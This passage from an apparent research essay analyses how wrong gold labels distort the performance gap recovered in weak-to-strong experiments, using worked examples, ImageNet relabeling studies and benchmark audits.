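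If the errors are independent, solving the formula for true accuracy gives a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), and no model can score above 1 − e. A model that scores higher must be repeating some of the label errors. Lang and colleagues' BoolQ ceiling model scored 89.91%. With independent errors in 10% of the labels, its true accuracy would be 99.9%, which is hard to believe. With 5% wrong, it would be 94.3%. So either BoolQ's error rate is well below 10%, or the model shares some of the annotators' mistakes. Clark and colleagues' sample is too small to determine which.

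### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, as in ImageNet, the model and the gold label can both be wrong and still disagree. If b is the share of items on which both are wrong, and j the share on which they give the same wrong answer, then

m = a − e + b + j

For independent errors, b = e(1 − a). Let c be the chance that two wrong answers to the same item match. Then j = ce(1 − a), and

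m = a(1 − e − ce) + ce

As in the yes/no case, this multiplies every difference between models by the same factor, so PGR doesn't change. If wrong answers are spread evenly over K classes, c is 1/(K − 1). With ten classes and an 8% error rate, the factor is 0.91, compared with 0.84 for yes/no items, because a model's wrong answer is seldom scored as correct for matching a wrong label. The three measured accuracies would be 0.647, 0.756 and 0.811.

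The cancellation requires c to be the same for all three models, which may not hold on ImageNet. A strong model that misidentifies a terrier will probably name a similar breed, which may be the one the annotators wrongly chose. A weak model's wrong answers may be more scattered. A larger share of the strong model's mistakes would then match wrong labels and be scored as correct.

### When models repeat the labelers' mistakes

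The assumption that model errors are independent of label errors is doubtful whenever label errors are systematic, because a model trained on gold labels can learn to repeat them. For yes/no items, the difference between two models' measured accuracies is their true difference plus twice the difference in j, the share of items that both the model and the gold label get wrong. Label errors can therefore raise or lower the performance gap recovered (PGR).

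Suppose the ceiling model learns half of the label errors, so that its j is 0.04, while the other two models' errors stay independent of the label errors. The ceiling model's measured accuracy is then 0.88 − 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.88, instead of 0.819. The student's measured gain is still 10.1 points, but the measured gap is now 21.2 points. PGR therefore falls to 0.48, even though the student really recovered two-thirds of the gap.

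Suppose that the supervisor learns half of the label errors and passes most of them on to the student. Their shared error rates are 0.04 and 0.03, and the ceiling's errors are independent. Measured accuracy is 0.70 for the supervisor and 0.80 for the student, each about three points higher than with independent errors. The student's gain over the supervisor hardly changes, but the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling shrinks to 11.9 points, so PGR rises to 0.84.

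| Models that repeat label errors beyond chance | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True accuracies) | 0.700 | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.67 |
| None | 0.668 | 0.769 | 0.819 | 0.67 |
| Ceiling (j = 0.04) | 0.668 | 0.769 | 0.880 | 0.48 |
| Supervisor (j = 0.04) and student (j = 0.03) | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.84 |
| All three (j = 0.04) | 0.700 | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.67 |

In the last row, PGR stays correct because all three models share the labelers' mistakes equally. Each model loses 4 points on items where only the label is wrong and gains 4 points on items where it repeats the label's mistake. More generally, PGR stays correct if j is a linear function of true accuracy. In the example, the student's accuracy is two-thirds of the way from the supervisor's to the ceiling's, so its j would also have to be two-thirds of the way between theirs. Independent errors meet this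 condition, but there is no obvious reason why learned errors should.

If nothing is known about j, we can infer very little from the measured PGR. With the true accuracies and e fixed as above, it could be anything from −2 to 6. These extremes are unrealistic, since they require a model to repeat every label error or none, but they show how much the interpretation of PGR depends on what we assume about shared errors. Lam and Stork also derived bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its errors may depend on the labeler's, and Cormack and Kołcz describe those bounds as wide.

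Researchers can measure j if they have both the recorded and the true labels for some items. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text classification benchmark with real-world label errors, measures the share of mislabeled validation items on which the model predicts the recorded wrong label. This share is j/e in the notation used here. It is 0.5 for the ceiling in the third row of the table. With independent errors on yes/no items, it would equal the model's ordinary error rate, 0.12.

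### Errors that depend on the class or the difficulty

Even if no model has learned any labeling mistakes, PGR can also change when label errors are more common on some kinds of items than on others.

One such pattern arises in converted multiple-choice tasks, where an answer key that omits a correct option mislabels only items whose true answer is yes. Suppose that half of the items are truly yes, and that 12% of these and 4% of the others are mislabeled, so the overall error rate is still 8%. The supervisor and the ceiling are equally accurate on both kinds of item, but the student gets 90% of the yes items and 74% of the no items right. Most of the student's improvement is then on the yes items, where the more frequent label errors reduce the measured improvement more, and the measured PGR is 0.62. If the student's two accuracies are swapped, the measured PGR is 0.71. Both are fairly close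 to the true 0.67, so errors that differ by class seem to matter less than shared errors, at least at these rates.

Difficulty can matter more. Suppose a fifth of the items are hard and 28% of those are mislabeled, while only 3% of the easy items are. That again makes 8% overall. The models' accuracies are:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
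| Student | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Ceiling | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The student recovers the whole gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling on easy items and none of it on hard items. Within each group, the models' errors are independent of the label errors. The measured accuracies are 0.688 for the weak supervisor, 0.801 for the student and 0.827 for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.81. The student still looks closer to the ceiling than it is, because the ceiling is better only on the hard items, where so many labels are wrong that its measured advantage is less than half its true one.

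This pattern is also invented, but it is plausible. People probably mislabel hard items more often, and a weak supervisor would probably teach those items badly. If the student instead made most of its gains on hard items, the same label errors would hide those gains and lower PGR.

### When noisy labels still rank models correctly

Many comparisons don't need an accurate PGR. To tell which of two training methods is better, a researcher only needs their scores to be in the right order, and wrong labels are much less likely to change that order than to distort the PGR.

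Dorner and Hardt (2024) analyzed this problem for yes/no classifiers in *Don't Label Twice*. They found that, with independent errors, the expected measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e, the same factor as above. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better model scores higher on average, and will almost certainly score higher if there are enough test items.

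Dorner and Hardt also allowed the label errors to depend on the models' errors. Only items on which the two models disagree affect the comparison. They showed that the better model still scores higher on average if the labels are at least as accurate on the items that only it gets right as on the items that only the worse model gets right. This condition is often plausible, because the items that a better model misses tend to be hard for annotators too. The condition can fail if the worse model has learned more of the label errors, for instance by training on part of the test set. By the formula for m, the worse model scores higher when its j exceeds the better model's by more than half of their true difference. In the running example, the student would outscore the ceiling if it repeated label errors on an extra 3% of all items, and PGR would then be above 1.

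The paper's main result is that someone with a fixed labeling budget should usually collect one label each for many items rather than several labels each for fewer items. If every annotator is wrong on 8% of items, independently of the others, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate to 1.8% and makes the measured difference between two models about 15% larger. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items cuts the sampling error by 42%, which improves the comparison far more.

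Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that most of the annotator population would give, so an item that misleads nearly everyone has no label error. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover such systematic mistakes. It also concerns only the order of the models, whereas PGR depends on the relative size of two differences in accuracy. In the example with hard items, the wrong labels leave all three models in the correct order but raise PGR from 0.67 to 0.81.

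Dorner and Hardt leave the ranking problem open for more than two classes. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved the narrower result that a perfect classifier has the highest measured accuracy of any classifier, 1 − e, if the chance of each labeling mistake depends only on the true class and the correct label is always more likely than any particular wrong one.

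This does not determine how two imperfect models will rank. With the earlier label error rates of 12% for yes items and 4% for no items, a model with a true accuracy of 90% that errs only on yes items would have a measured accuracy of 84.4%. A model with a true accuracy of 91% that errs only on no items would measure 83.7%. The less accurate model scores higher because its mistakes fall on the items whose labels are wrong more often.

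Noisy labels can be good enough for choosing between models. Chen and colleagues tested this on Clothing1M, a large image dataset with real labeling mistakes. They trained a model and picked its best checkpoint twice, once using 14,000 cleanly labeled images and once using 14,000 images from the noisy training data. On a clean test set, the checkpoint picked with clean labels scored 68.99% and the one picked with noisy labels scored 69.12%.

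Cormack and Kołcz ran 17 spam filters on 80,476 emails from Enron, the American energy company. They scored the filters against three sets of labels, one from the organizers of a spam-filtering competition and two from volunteers on the web. The volunteers' labels disagreed with the organizers' on 6.9% of the emails. The three resulting rankings of the filters differed in places, but none of the reversals was statistically significant.

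The size of the differences changed much more. The best filter had an error rate of 1.82% by the organizers' labels and 6.76% by one set of volunteers' labels, and the worst had 5.99% and 9.71%. So the gap between them shrank by 29%, from 4.17 points to 2.95. Cormack and Kołcz put the error rates of the two sets of labels at 2.7% and 5.2%. If the label errors had been independent of the filters' errors, those rates would have shrunk the gap by only about 5%, so the two must have been related.

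Even so, a ratio like PGR would have changed little. If the worst filter stands in for the supervisor and the best for the ceiling, each of the other 15 filters covers some fraction of the gap between them. Switching from the organizers' labels to the volunteers' changes that fraction by at most 0.07, and some of that change is probably sampling error.

This is encouraging, but all 17 filters trained on the same volunteers' labels, so they all had the same opportunity to learn the volunteers' mistakes. In weak-to-strong experiments, the strong student and the ceiling model train on different labels, which could easily give them different values of j.

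### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare its results with those of an established test, the reference standard, which may itself miss cases.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the reference standard finds 90 of them and raises no false alarms. A perfect new test would find all 100, but the researchers would count the ten extra cases as false alarms and conclude that the test is 99% accurate. Another new test might miss the same ten patients as the reference standard, perhaps because both detect a substance that is scarce in early disease. Because the two sets of errors are dependent, that test would appear to be 100% accurate and score higher than the perfect test, although its true accuracy is 99%.

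One response is to estimate the error rates of all the sources together, without treating any of them as the truth. Dawid and Skene developed their method to do this with reports on patients from clinicians who might disagree or make mistakes. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, notes that most later models of this kind assume that labelers err independently given the correct answer. Su's method for testing classifiers allows dependent labelers and gives a range of plausible accuracies, but it needs the probabilities of the various labeling mistakes as input.

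*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves the yes/no case exactly for three classifiers with independent errors. Their three answers to an item can combine in eight ways. Counting how often each combination occurs gives enough equations to find the share of items whose true answer is yes, and each classifier's accuracy on yes items and on no items. The equations have two solutions, one being the other with yes and no swapped, so one still needs a rough idea of which is right.

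The same equations can also be used to detect dependent errors. The true share of yes items in a finite test set must be a ratio of whole numbers, but if the errors are dependent, the formula almost always gives an irrational number, which can't be written as such a ratio. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues concede that this has limited practical use, because real classifiers nearly always have somewhat dependent errors.

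This method can't replace gold labels for the supervisor, student and ceiling, because the student learns from the supervisor's answers and their errors are therefore related by design. The supervisor and the ceiling can also learn the same mistakes from the gold labels. To estimate j for these models, people have to review the items afresh, including those on which the model and the gold label agree.

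## What the ceiling and the supervisor learn from wrong labels

Dataset makers usually have the same annotators label all the items under the same instructions, then split the items into a training set and a test set. Both sets therefore contain the same kinds of mistakes. A model that learns these mistakes in training scores higher on the test by repeating them.

Suppose 8% of the labels in a yes/no dataset are wrong, 5% through mistakes that follow a pattern and 3% through random slips. A model that always gives the true answer scores 92% against these labels. A model that has learned the pattern and is right on everything else scores 97%, although its true accuracy is only 95%. The strong ceiling trains directly on gold labels, so it has the best opportunity to learn such a pattern.

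### Which mistakes a model can learn

Burns and colleagues designed their synthetic experiments to study errors in weak labels, but the results should apply to any training labels. In the simplest experiment, they ran SciQ questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal features, the numbers it uses to represent each question. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only some of these features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce anything the supervisor did. The supervisor learned from 10,000 items and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

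When the student trained on the supervisor's predictions, it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. The two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right, so the student must have copied many of the errors. Burns and colleagues then trained the student on gold labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its training labels. They also randomly flipped some of the predictions of a supervisor with 300 features. Trained on these labels, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

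Human-made labels probably resemble this last set, with random slips on top of consistent mistakes. A model's best prediction for an item is the label that most similar items have. Random slips rarely change that majority label, but a consistent mistake can make it wrong. A ceiling model with enough training data will therefore tend to learn the consistent mistakes but not the random slips. With little data, the slips will also lower its accuracy.

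Full finetuning on the language datasets gave similar results. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest items, students learned the errors quickly. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then started to copy its errors. In an extreme test, the team added the supervisor's label to every prompt, so that students could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 for plain finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the added confidence term.

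None of these label sets contained patterns of human error. Some human mistakes are probably easy to learn, such as a tendency to reject answers with odd wording, but others, such as confusing two similar species of snake, may be too hard for a small model to learn.

### From gold labels to supervisor to student

In the language tasks, the weak supervisor trains on one half of a dataset and labels the other half to train the student. It never sees the gold labels for the second half, so isolated annotator errors there can't affect the student's training. But the supervisor may learn a systematic error from the first half and repeat it in the labels it gives the student.

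This can happen only if the supervisor can learn the pattern and the student then copies it. The ceiling model is larger than the supervisor and learns directly from the gold labels, so it can also learn patterns that are too subtle for the supervisor to pass on. The ceiling's j is therefore probably higher than the supervisor's and the student's, which would lower PGR, except where the patterns are simple enough for all three models to learn.

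Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain finetuning often agreed with their supervisor noticeably more than its accuracy would suggest, so they had copied some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and the confidence term reduced copying further. Large students might therefore also drop many of the label errors that a supervisor passes on.

The measurement can't confirm this because it uses the gold labels to decide what counts as a mistake. When a supervisor repeats a label error, its answer is scored as correct, and a student that doesn't repeat the error is scored as wrong on a question its supervisor got right. If the confidence term helps students avoid label errors inherited from their supervisors, some of that benefit is missing from the scores or even lowers them.

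Students can also pick up annotators' mistakes from pretraining, independently of the supervisor. The pretraining text comes largely from people, who may share the annotators' misconceptions, and it may include parts of the datasets. The ceiling starts from the same pretrained model, so this should raise j for both the student and the ceiling.

### Rankings on mislabeled photographs

The best evidence that real models learn human labeling mistakes comes from ImageNet. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 pretrained models on the 1,428 validation images for which most Mechanical Turk workers had preferred a different label. They ranked the models by accuracy on the original labels and then on the corrected ones. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th, and Xception fell from 2nd to 24th. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from 34th to 1st.

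Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set. The 1,428 images are only 2.9% of those with a clear label, so a 20-point difference between two models on these images adds 0.6 points to the difference in their overall scores. Northcutt and colleagues also simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labeled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once mislabeled images made up 9% of the set.

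They report a similar reversal among 13 models on CIFAR-10, another image dataset, but this adds little evidence because the workers agreed on a clear correction for only 18 of its images.

A serious objection to the ImageNet result is that ResNet-50 helped produce the corrected labels. It flagged the suspicious images, and the alternative label it suggested became the correction whenever the workers accepted it. Models that resemble ResNet-50 should therefore score well on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd, and ResNet-18 has a similar design. Some of the reversal is also automatic, because a prediction that matches the original label can't match the correction too.

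Later relabeling supports the objection. Volkov and colleagues rescored four recent models on 1,398 of the corrected images. All four scored between 55.9% and 57.7% on Northcutt and colleagues' labels. On the ReImageNet labels, the three multimodal language models (which take images and text) scored between 63.3% and 64.5%, while EVA-02, a strong image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, scored 69.8%. ReImageNet accepts several labels for some images, which helps every model, but EVA-02 gained about twice as much as the others.

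A likely reason is that some of the corrections were wrong and EVA-02 had correctly predicted the original label. The workers accepted ResNet-50's suggestions more readily than experts did. NASNet was not among the rescored models, but it may have lost points in the same way, so its fall to 29th probably exaggerates how many label errors it had learned.

### How often strong models repeat a wrong label

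ReImageNet's annotators relabeled every image, so the dataset also allows a test that doesn't depend on ResNet-50. Volkov and colleagues measured models' accuracy against both the original and new labels on the 48,114 images that show at least one listed object. Models trained on ImageNet labels scored up to 1.2 points higher with the new labels, while multimodal language models scored 5 to 6 points higher. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models that rely less on labeled training data are more sensitive to label quality.

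Part of the gain comes from accepting several labels for one image. The paper does not report that part separately, but its figures give a minimum. GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, or about 2,450 images, but it gave a valid answer on only about 1,830 of the images whose original label was wrong. For at least 620 of the gained images, or 1.3 points, the original label must therefore have been valid and GPT-5.4 gave another valid or equivalent label. The remaining 3.8 points could come from correcting wrong labels or from accepting several labels.

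The same figures give a minimum for how often a model repeated a wrong label. EVA-02 agreed with the original label on about 43,940 images. Among images whose original label was valid, it gave a valid answer on only about 42,570, so at least 1,370 or so of its agreements must be on images whose original label was wrong.

| Model | How it learned to classify | Original labels | New labels | Wrong labels repeated, out of 4,150 |
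|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General training on text and images | 72.5% | 77.6% | No useful minimum |
| SigLIP2-g | Matching images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | At least 580 |
| DINOv3 | Image features learned without labels, then compared with labeled images | 86.5% | 87.7% | At least 830 |
| EVA-02 | Training on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | At least 1,370 |

EVA-02's score barely changed because it gained about 1,400 images on which the original labels had marked a valid answer wrong, and lost about as many on which it had repeated a wrong label. Its j is at least 2.8% of all images, or about a third of the label errors.

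Some of this may have causes other than learning the annotators' mistakes. A model may confuse two snakes because they look alike, just as people do, and some of the ReImageNet labels may be wrong. SigLIP2-g repeated at least 580 wrong labels without the same training on ImageNet labels. A repeated error earns a point whatever its cause.

Beyer and colleagues measured how well models predict which of several valid labels a dataset records. They compared the models with a hypothetical guesser who picks at random from all the valid labels for an image. In the "desktop computer" class, where most pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the guesser would match the recorded label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, and VGG16, an older network, matched it 60.0% of the time.

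Some of that advantage may be legitimate, if the models name the most prominent object and the labels tend to do the same. But Beyer and colleagues found that top models beat the guesser across 253 ambiguous classes, and they attribute much of the recent progress on ImageNet to such biases. VGG16 did worse than the guesser in some of these classes. On pictures of swings, for instance, it scored 72.0%, while the guesser scored 87.5% and the two newer models scored 94.0% and 100%. Stronger models therefore seem to gain more from labeling habits, and when a ceiling gains more than its supervisor, the gap between their scores is too large.

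### Reworking the ImageNet weak-to-strong result

Burns and colleagues ran one weak-to-strong experiment on ImageNet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs from the validation set. The students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without any labels. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each model, using 40,000 of the photographs, and tested on the other 10,000.

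| Student model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ceilings learned from the gold labels of the 40,000 validation photographs, so their training and test labels came from the same set. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's much larger training set. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the contents of some classes differ between the two sets. The ceilings could therefore have learned labeling habits specific to the validation set that AlexNet could not pass on.

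Suppose that one point of the smaller ceiling's score came from labeling habits that the supervisor and student did not share. Without that point, the ceiling would score 62.7%, and PGR would be 4.1/6.1, or 67%. Taking two points off the larger ceiling would raise the larger model's PGR from 41.5% to 47%. The smaller model's PGR is more sensitive because its supervisor and ceiling are only 7.1 points apart.

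The error could also make PGR too high. If AlexNet and the smaller student each gained one point from habits that the ceiling had not learned, removing that point from both scores would lower PGR to 4.1/8.1, or 51%. If all three models gained one point from the same habits, removing it would leave PGR at 58%.

Effects of one or two points are realistic. DINOv3, a later model from the same line, repeated wrong labels on at least 1.7% of images. But DINOv3 is much more accurate than either DINO ceiling, and the ceilings had only about 40 labeled photographs per class from which to learn any habits. Only the differences between the three models matter, and these figures don't measure them.

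The ReImageNet labels cover all 10,000 test photographs, so anyone with the models' predictions could rescore the experiment directly. They would need to decide whether to accept any valid label or use only photographs with exactly one valid label.

### Students that outscore the ceiling

Wrong gold labels are one possible cause of a PGR above 100%, since they could make the ceiling's training data worse. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports several PGRs above 100% on two sets of math problems, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH.

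The method has two stages. A small chat model writes ten answers to each question, and researchers keep the questions on which enough answers agree. They train the strong model on these, have it answer the discarded questions, and filter its answers in the same way. They then train the original strong model on both filtered sets. The best PGR was 120.5% for Llama 3 on GSM8K, 121.3% for Llama 3 on MATH, and 126.8% for DeepSeek on MATH.

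Each of these is the best of 20 or more combinations of filtering thresholds, chosen by test score, and the paper describes no separate validation set. The margins are also small. On MATH, the best DeepSeek student solved 21.8% of 500 test problems and the ceiling solved 19.6%, a difference of 11 problems. When the researchers retested ten of the two-stage DeepSeek students on the full set of 5,000 problems, the best student's PGR fell from 126.8% to 107.2%, and the number of students above 100% fell from six to three. Chance and selection therefore explain much of the excess over 100%, though perhaps not all of it.

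The training texts differed in form as well as correctness. The ceilings learned from the datasets' own solutions, while the students learned from step-by-step answers written by chat models, which may be easier to imitate. The form of the answers matters, because students trained on answers without reasoning did worse than their supervisors. On SciQ, where student and ceiling both learn simple classification labels, the same method gave PGRs of only 66.1% and 60.8%.

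Filtering may also help because training the ceiling on every item does not always produce the best performance a model can reach. When Burns and colleagues trained models on gold-labeled items of increasing difficulty, smaller models got worse once the training set included items beyond their ability. Wrong labels may contribute to that decline, since a mislabeled item is likely to look difficult by the paper's measure.

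Wrong gold labels seem unlikely to be the main reason for the mathematics results, because they would have to harm the ceiling more than the supervisor's mistakes harm the student. The DeepSeek supervisor solved only 11.4% of the MATH test problems, and its best student used a threshold that required three of ten answers to agree. That student's training data almost certainly contained far more wrong answers than the gold solutions did.

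### Choosing methods and stopping points by gold score

Researchers also use gold labels to choose between versions of a model, and this can favor a version that shares more of the label errors. In the running example, where 8% of labels are wrong, a student with a true accuracy of 0.82 and errors independent of the label errors scores 0.769 against the gold labels. Suppose a checkpoint from another point in training has a true accuracy of 0.81 but repeats the label errors on 2.5% of all items. It scores 0.78, so a researcher who selects by gold score will choose it. That choice raises measured PGR from 0.67 to 0.74 but lowers true PGR from 0.67 to 0.61.

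In Burns and colleagues' diagnostic, stopping at the best gold score on language tasks gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping at the best agreement with weak labels. On reward modeling, it typically added about 5 points compared with the end of training. Much of this gain is probably a real benefit of stopping before the student copies its supervisor's errors. Some is luck, as they acknowledge, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Any preference for checkpoints that share the annotators' mistakes would also increase the gain, and the experiment can't separate the three effects.

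In the main language experiments, training was stopped based on agreement with the weak labels, which is legitimate because it needs no gold labels. This method can still favor students that have inherited label errors, because agreeing with the supervisor includes agreeing with the annotators' mistakes that the supervisor repeats.

Burns and colleagues held out some of the datasets, which protects against methods that do well on the tuning datasets by chance. It protects less against methods that make students answer more like crowd workers in general, because crowd workers also labeled many of the held-out datasets.

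The same kind of selection can affect a whole field. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that researchers spent years choosing designs by their scores on ImageNet's original labels, and so may have favored networks that predict its labeling mistakes. They could not distinguish this from two other explanations: large networks may learn more of the errors in the training labels, or they may lose more accuracy when corrected test labels don't follow the training labels' pattern.

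Beyer and colleagues found a trend that fits the suggestion. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on their new labels among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Chen and colleagues used noisy labels to pick a checkpoint on Clothing1M with no visible harm, but their checkpoints all came from one model and may have differed little in how many label errors they shared.

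## Whether a student better than its labelers is marked wrong

Burns and colleagues designed their experiment to prepare for models that are more capable than the people supervising them. If a student already answers some test items more accurately than the annotators did, each correct answer that differs from their label will lower its score.

### Four outcomes for one item

On a yes/no item, the student and the gold label can each be right or wrong.

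| | Gold label right | Gold label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | Student scores the point | Student loses the point, though its answer is true |
| Student wrong | Student loses the point | Student scores the point by repeating the labeler's mistake |

If a fraction e of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect student is marked wrong on each of those items and scores 1 − e. With an error rate of 8%, the student scores 92%, which is also the labelers' true accuracy.

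ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers instead of two, but a similar limit applies. Volkov and colleagues count the original label as valid for 43,964 of the 48,114 images that show a listed object. A model that made no mistakes, and always guessed which label the dataset records when several are valid, would score 91.4%. EVA-02 scored 91.3%, almost exactly that limit, partly because it repeated some of the dataset's wrong labels.

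A worse model can therefore outscore a better one by a wide margin. Suppose that 8% of the labels in a yes/no task are wrong. One model copies the labelers exactly. Another has a true accuracy of 0.97, and its errors are independent of theirs. On 10,000 items, the results would be:

| | Model that copies the labelers | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and label both right | 9,200 | 8,924 |
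| Only the model right | 0 | 776 |
| Only the label right | 0 | 276 |
| Model and label both wrong | 800 | 24 |
| True accuracy | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Measured accuracy | 1.00 | 0.895 |

The more accurate model is marked wrong on 1,052 answers, but 776 of those answers are correct. The share of correct answers among those marked wrong grows as models improve. With the same labels, and if the model's errors are independent of the labelers', the share is 17% for a model with a true accuracy of 0.70, 39% at 0.88 and 74% at 0.97.

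No real model copies its labelers exactly, since it can't predict their random slips. But a model that repeats only half of their mistakes gains as many points from wrong labels as it loses, so its score equals its true accuracy. It therefore scores higher than the 0.97 model whenever its true accuracy is above 0.895, even if it is less accurate.

Something close to this happened with ImageNet's photographs of weasels and related animals. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) scored models on 159 photographs from four classes (weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret) that an expert had relabeled. The original label matched the expert's on only 112 of them. EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet labels, scored 73.6% on the original labels and 80.5% on the expert's. The largest SigLIP 2 model, which learned by matching images with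 text, scored 67.9% on the original labels and 91.8% on the expert's.

Kisel and colleagues also report separate scores for the 112 correctly labeled photographs and the 47 mislabeled ones, which show where the difference comes from. SigLIP 2 gave the expert's answer on 42 of the mislabeled photographs and was marked wrong each time. It repeated the wrong label on four. EVA-02 gave the expert's answer on 27 and repeated the wrong label on 16. The sample is small, and these classes are among the worst in ImageNet, so the example shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

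### A student that beats its ceiling

A student that is better than the ceiling model should get a PGR above 1, but it may not if the ceiling model has learned some of the label errors.

Suppose again that 8% of the labels are wrong, and that the true accuracies are 0.70 for the supervisor, 0.90 for the student and 0.88 for the ceiling. The student has gained 20 points where the ceiling gained 18, so the true PGR is 1.11. If the ceiling repeats half of the label errors and the other two models' errors are independent of them, the measured accuracies are 0.668, 0.836 and 0.880. The measured PGR is

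(0.836 − 0.668) / (0.880 − 0.668) = 0.79

A researcher would report that the student recovered 79% of the gap. To reach a measured PGR of 1, this student would need a true accuracy of 0.952, more than seven points above the ceiling's 0.88. At any true accuracy between those two, it would be better than its ceiling but score lower.

It is hard to say whether students like this exist, because a student that avoids some of the annotators' systematic errors still has to overcome its supervisor's mistakes. The example is most realistic for a student already close to its ceiling.

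### Models that did better than the labels

Outside weak-to-strong experiments, some models have scored higher than human labels. Beyer and colleagues treated ImageNet's original labels as a model's predictions and scored them against their own new labels. The original labels agreed with the new ones on 90.02% of images. Two models did slightly better, NoisyStudent-L2 with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%, and a combination of three models reached 91.20%.

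Beyer and colleagues took the images where a model's prediction differed from the original label and only one of the two was correct under the new labels, then counted how often it was the prediction. For the best recent models, it was more than half the time. They describe this as annotators preferring the models' predictions, although nobody chose directly between a prediction and an original label.

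The best single model leads by only about 250 images out of 46,837, so the details of the relabeling matter. BiT-L was one of six models that proposed candidate labels to the annotators, which may have helped it, though NoisyStudent-L2 was not one of the six and did equally well. But for animal photographs, the original label counted as an extra vote, which helped the original labels. It is safest to conclude that the best models of 2020 matched the accuracy of the original labels and perhaps exceeded it.

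Nahum and colleagues found larger effects in text, where most of the labels that their group of models confidently contradicted were wrong. Correcting the errors they found raised GPT-4's accuracy on the 640 items from 0.73 to 0.83. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, rose from 0.81 to 0.93. They report this 12-point rise as a 15% improvement, measured relative to the old score. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model they had finetuned on data from the same datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and dropped from second place to eighth out of nine.

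The corrections probably exaggerate GPT-4's gain. GPT-4 was in the group of models, and the reviewers looked only at items where the group's average answer differed from the label, so every correction changed a label to the group's answer. Items where the models and the label were both wrong were not corrected. GPT-4o was not in the group, and its score rose from 0.81 to 0.91. That is somewhat better evidence, although GPT-4o may well make the same mistakes as GPT-4.

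Kisel and colleagues tested whether a model could also correct careful annotators. Their team had already relabeled 625 ImageNet classes, an early stage of the work that became ReImageNet. They then had annotators re-examine the images where these first-round labels contradicted the original ones. The annotators saw four answers in random order, without knowing where each came from: GPT-4o's, SigLIP 2's, the original label and the first-round label. On about 1,500 of these images, GPT-4o had given a valid class that differed from the first-round label.

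| Annotators' decision in the second round | Images with one first-round label | Images with several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer replaced the first-round label | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Both were valid | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| First-round label stayed, GPT-4o's answer rejected | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Neither was valid | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the disputes. Its accuracy on the whole set of hard images rose from 34% to 55% without any change to its answers. Seeing the model's answer may have swayed some annotators, even though they didn't know its source.

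The other half of the disputes are evidence against trusting the model. Siding with GPT-4o every time would have corrected about 370 wrong labels but replaced about 560 valid ones with wrong ones. Volkov and colleagues later summarized the rejected half as cases where the annotators were right and the model was wrong. That overstates the annotators' accuracy, since on 16.5% of the images with one first-round label, both the annotators and the model were wrong. The images were also unusually difficult, so the results don't carry over to ordinary ones.

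Recent coding and mathematics benchmarks have also rejected correct answers, although they use tests and reference answers instead of crowd labels. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to score solutions to 500 software problems. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass a faulty test by reproducing the original solution. Epoch AI (2026) found errors in 42% of the problems in its collection of very hard mathematics problems and published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An error in a problem does not always make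 the reference answer wrong, so e may have been below 42%.

### Gold labels, crowd labels and a model's own labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared what models learn from a benchmark's gold labels, from ordinary human labels, and from labels the model produced itself. To produce the model's own labels, an algorithm starts with a few random ones, then adds or revises one at a time. It looks for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other, as they would if two different answers to the same mathematics problem were both labeled correct.

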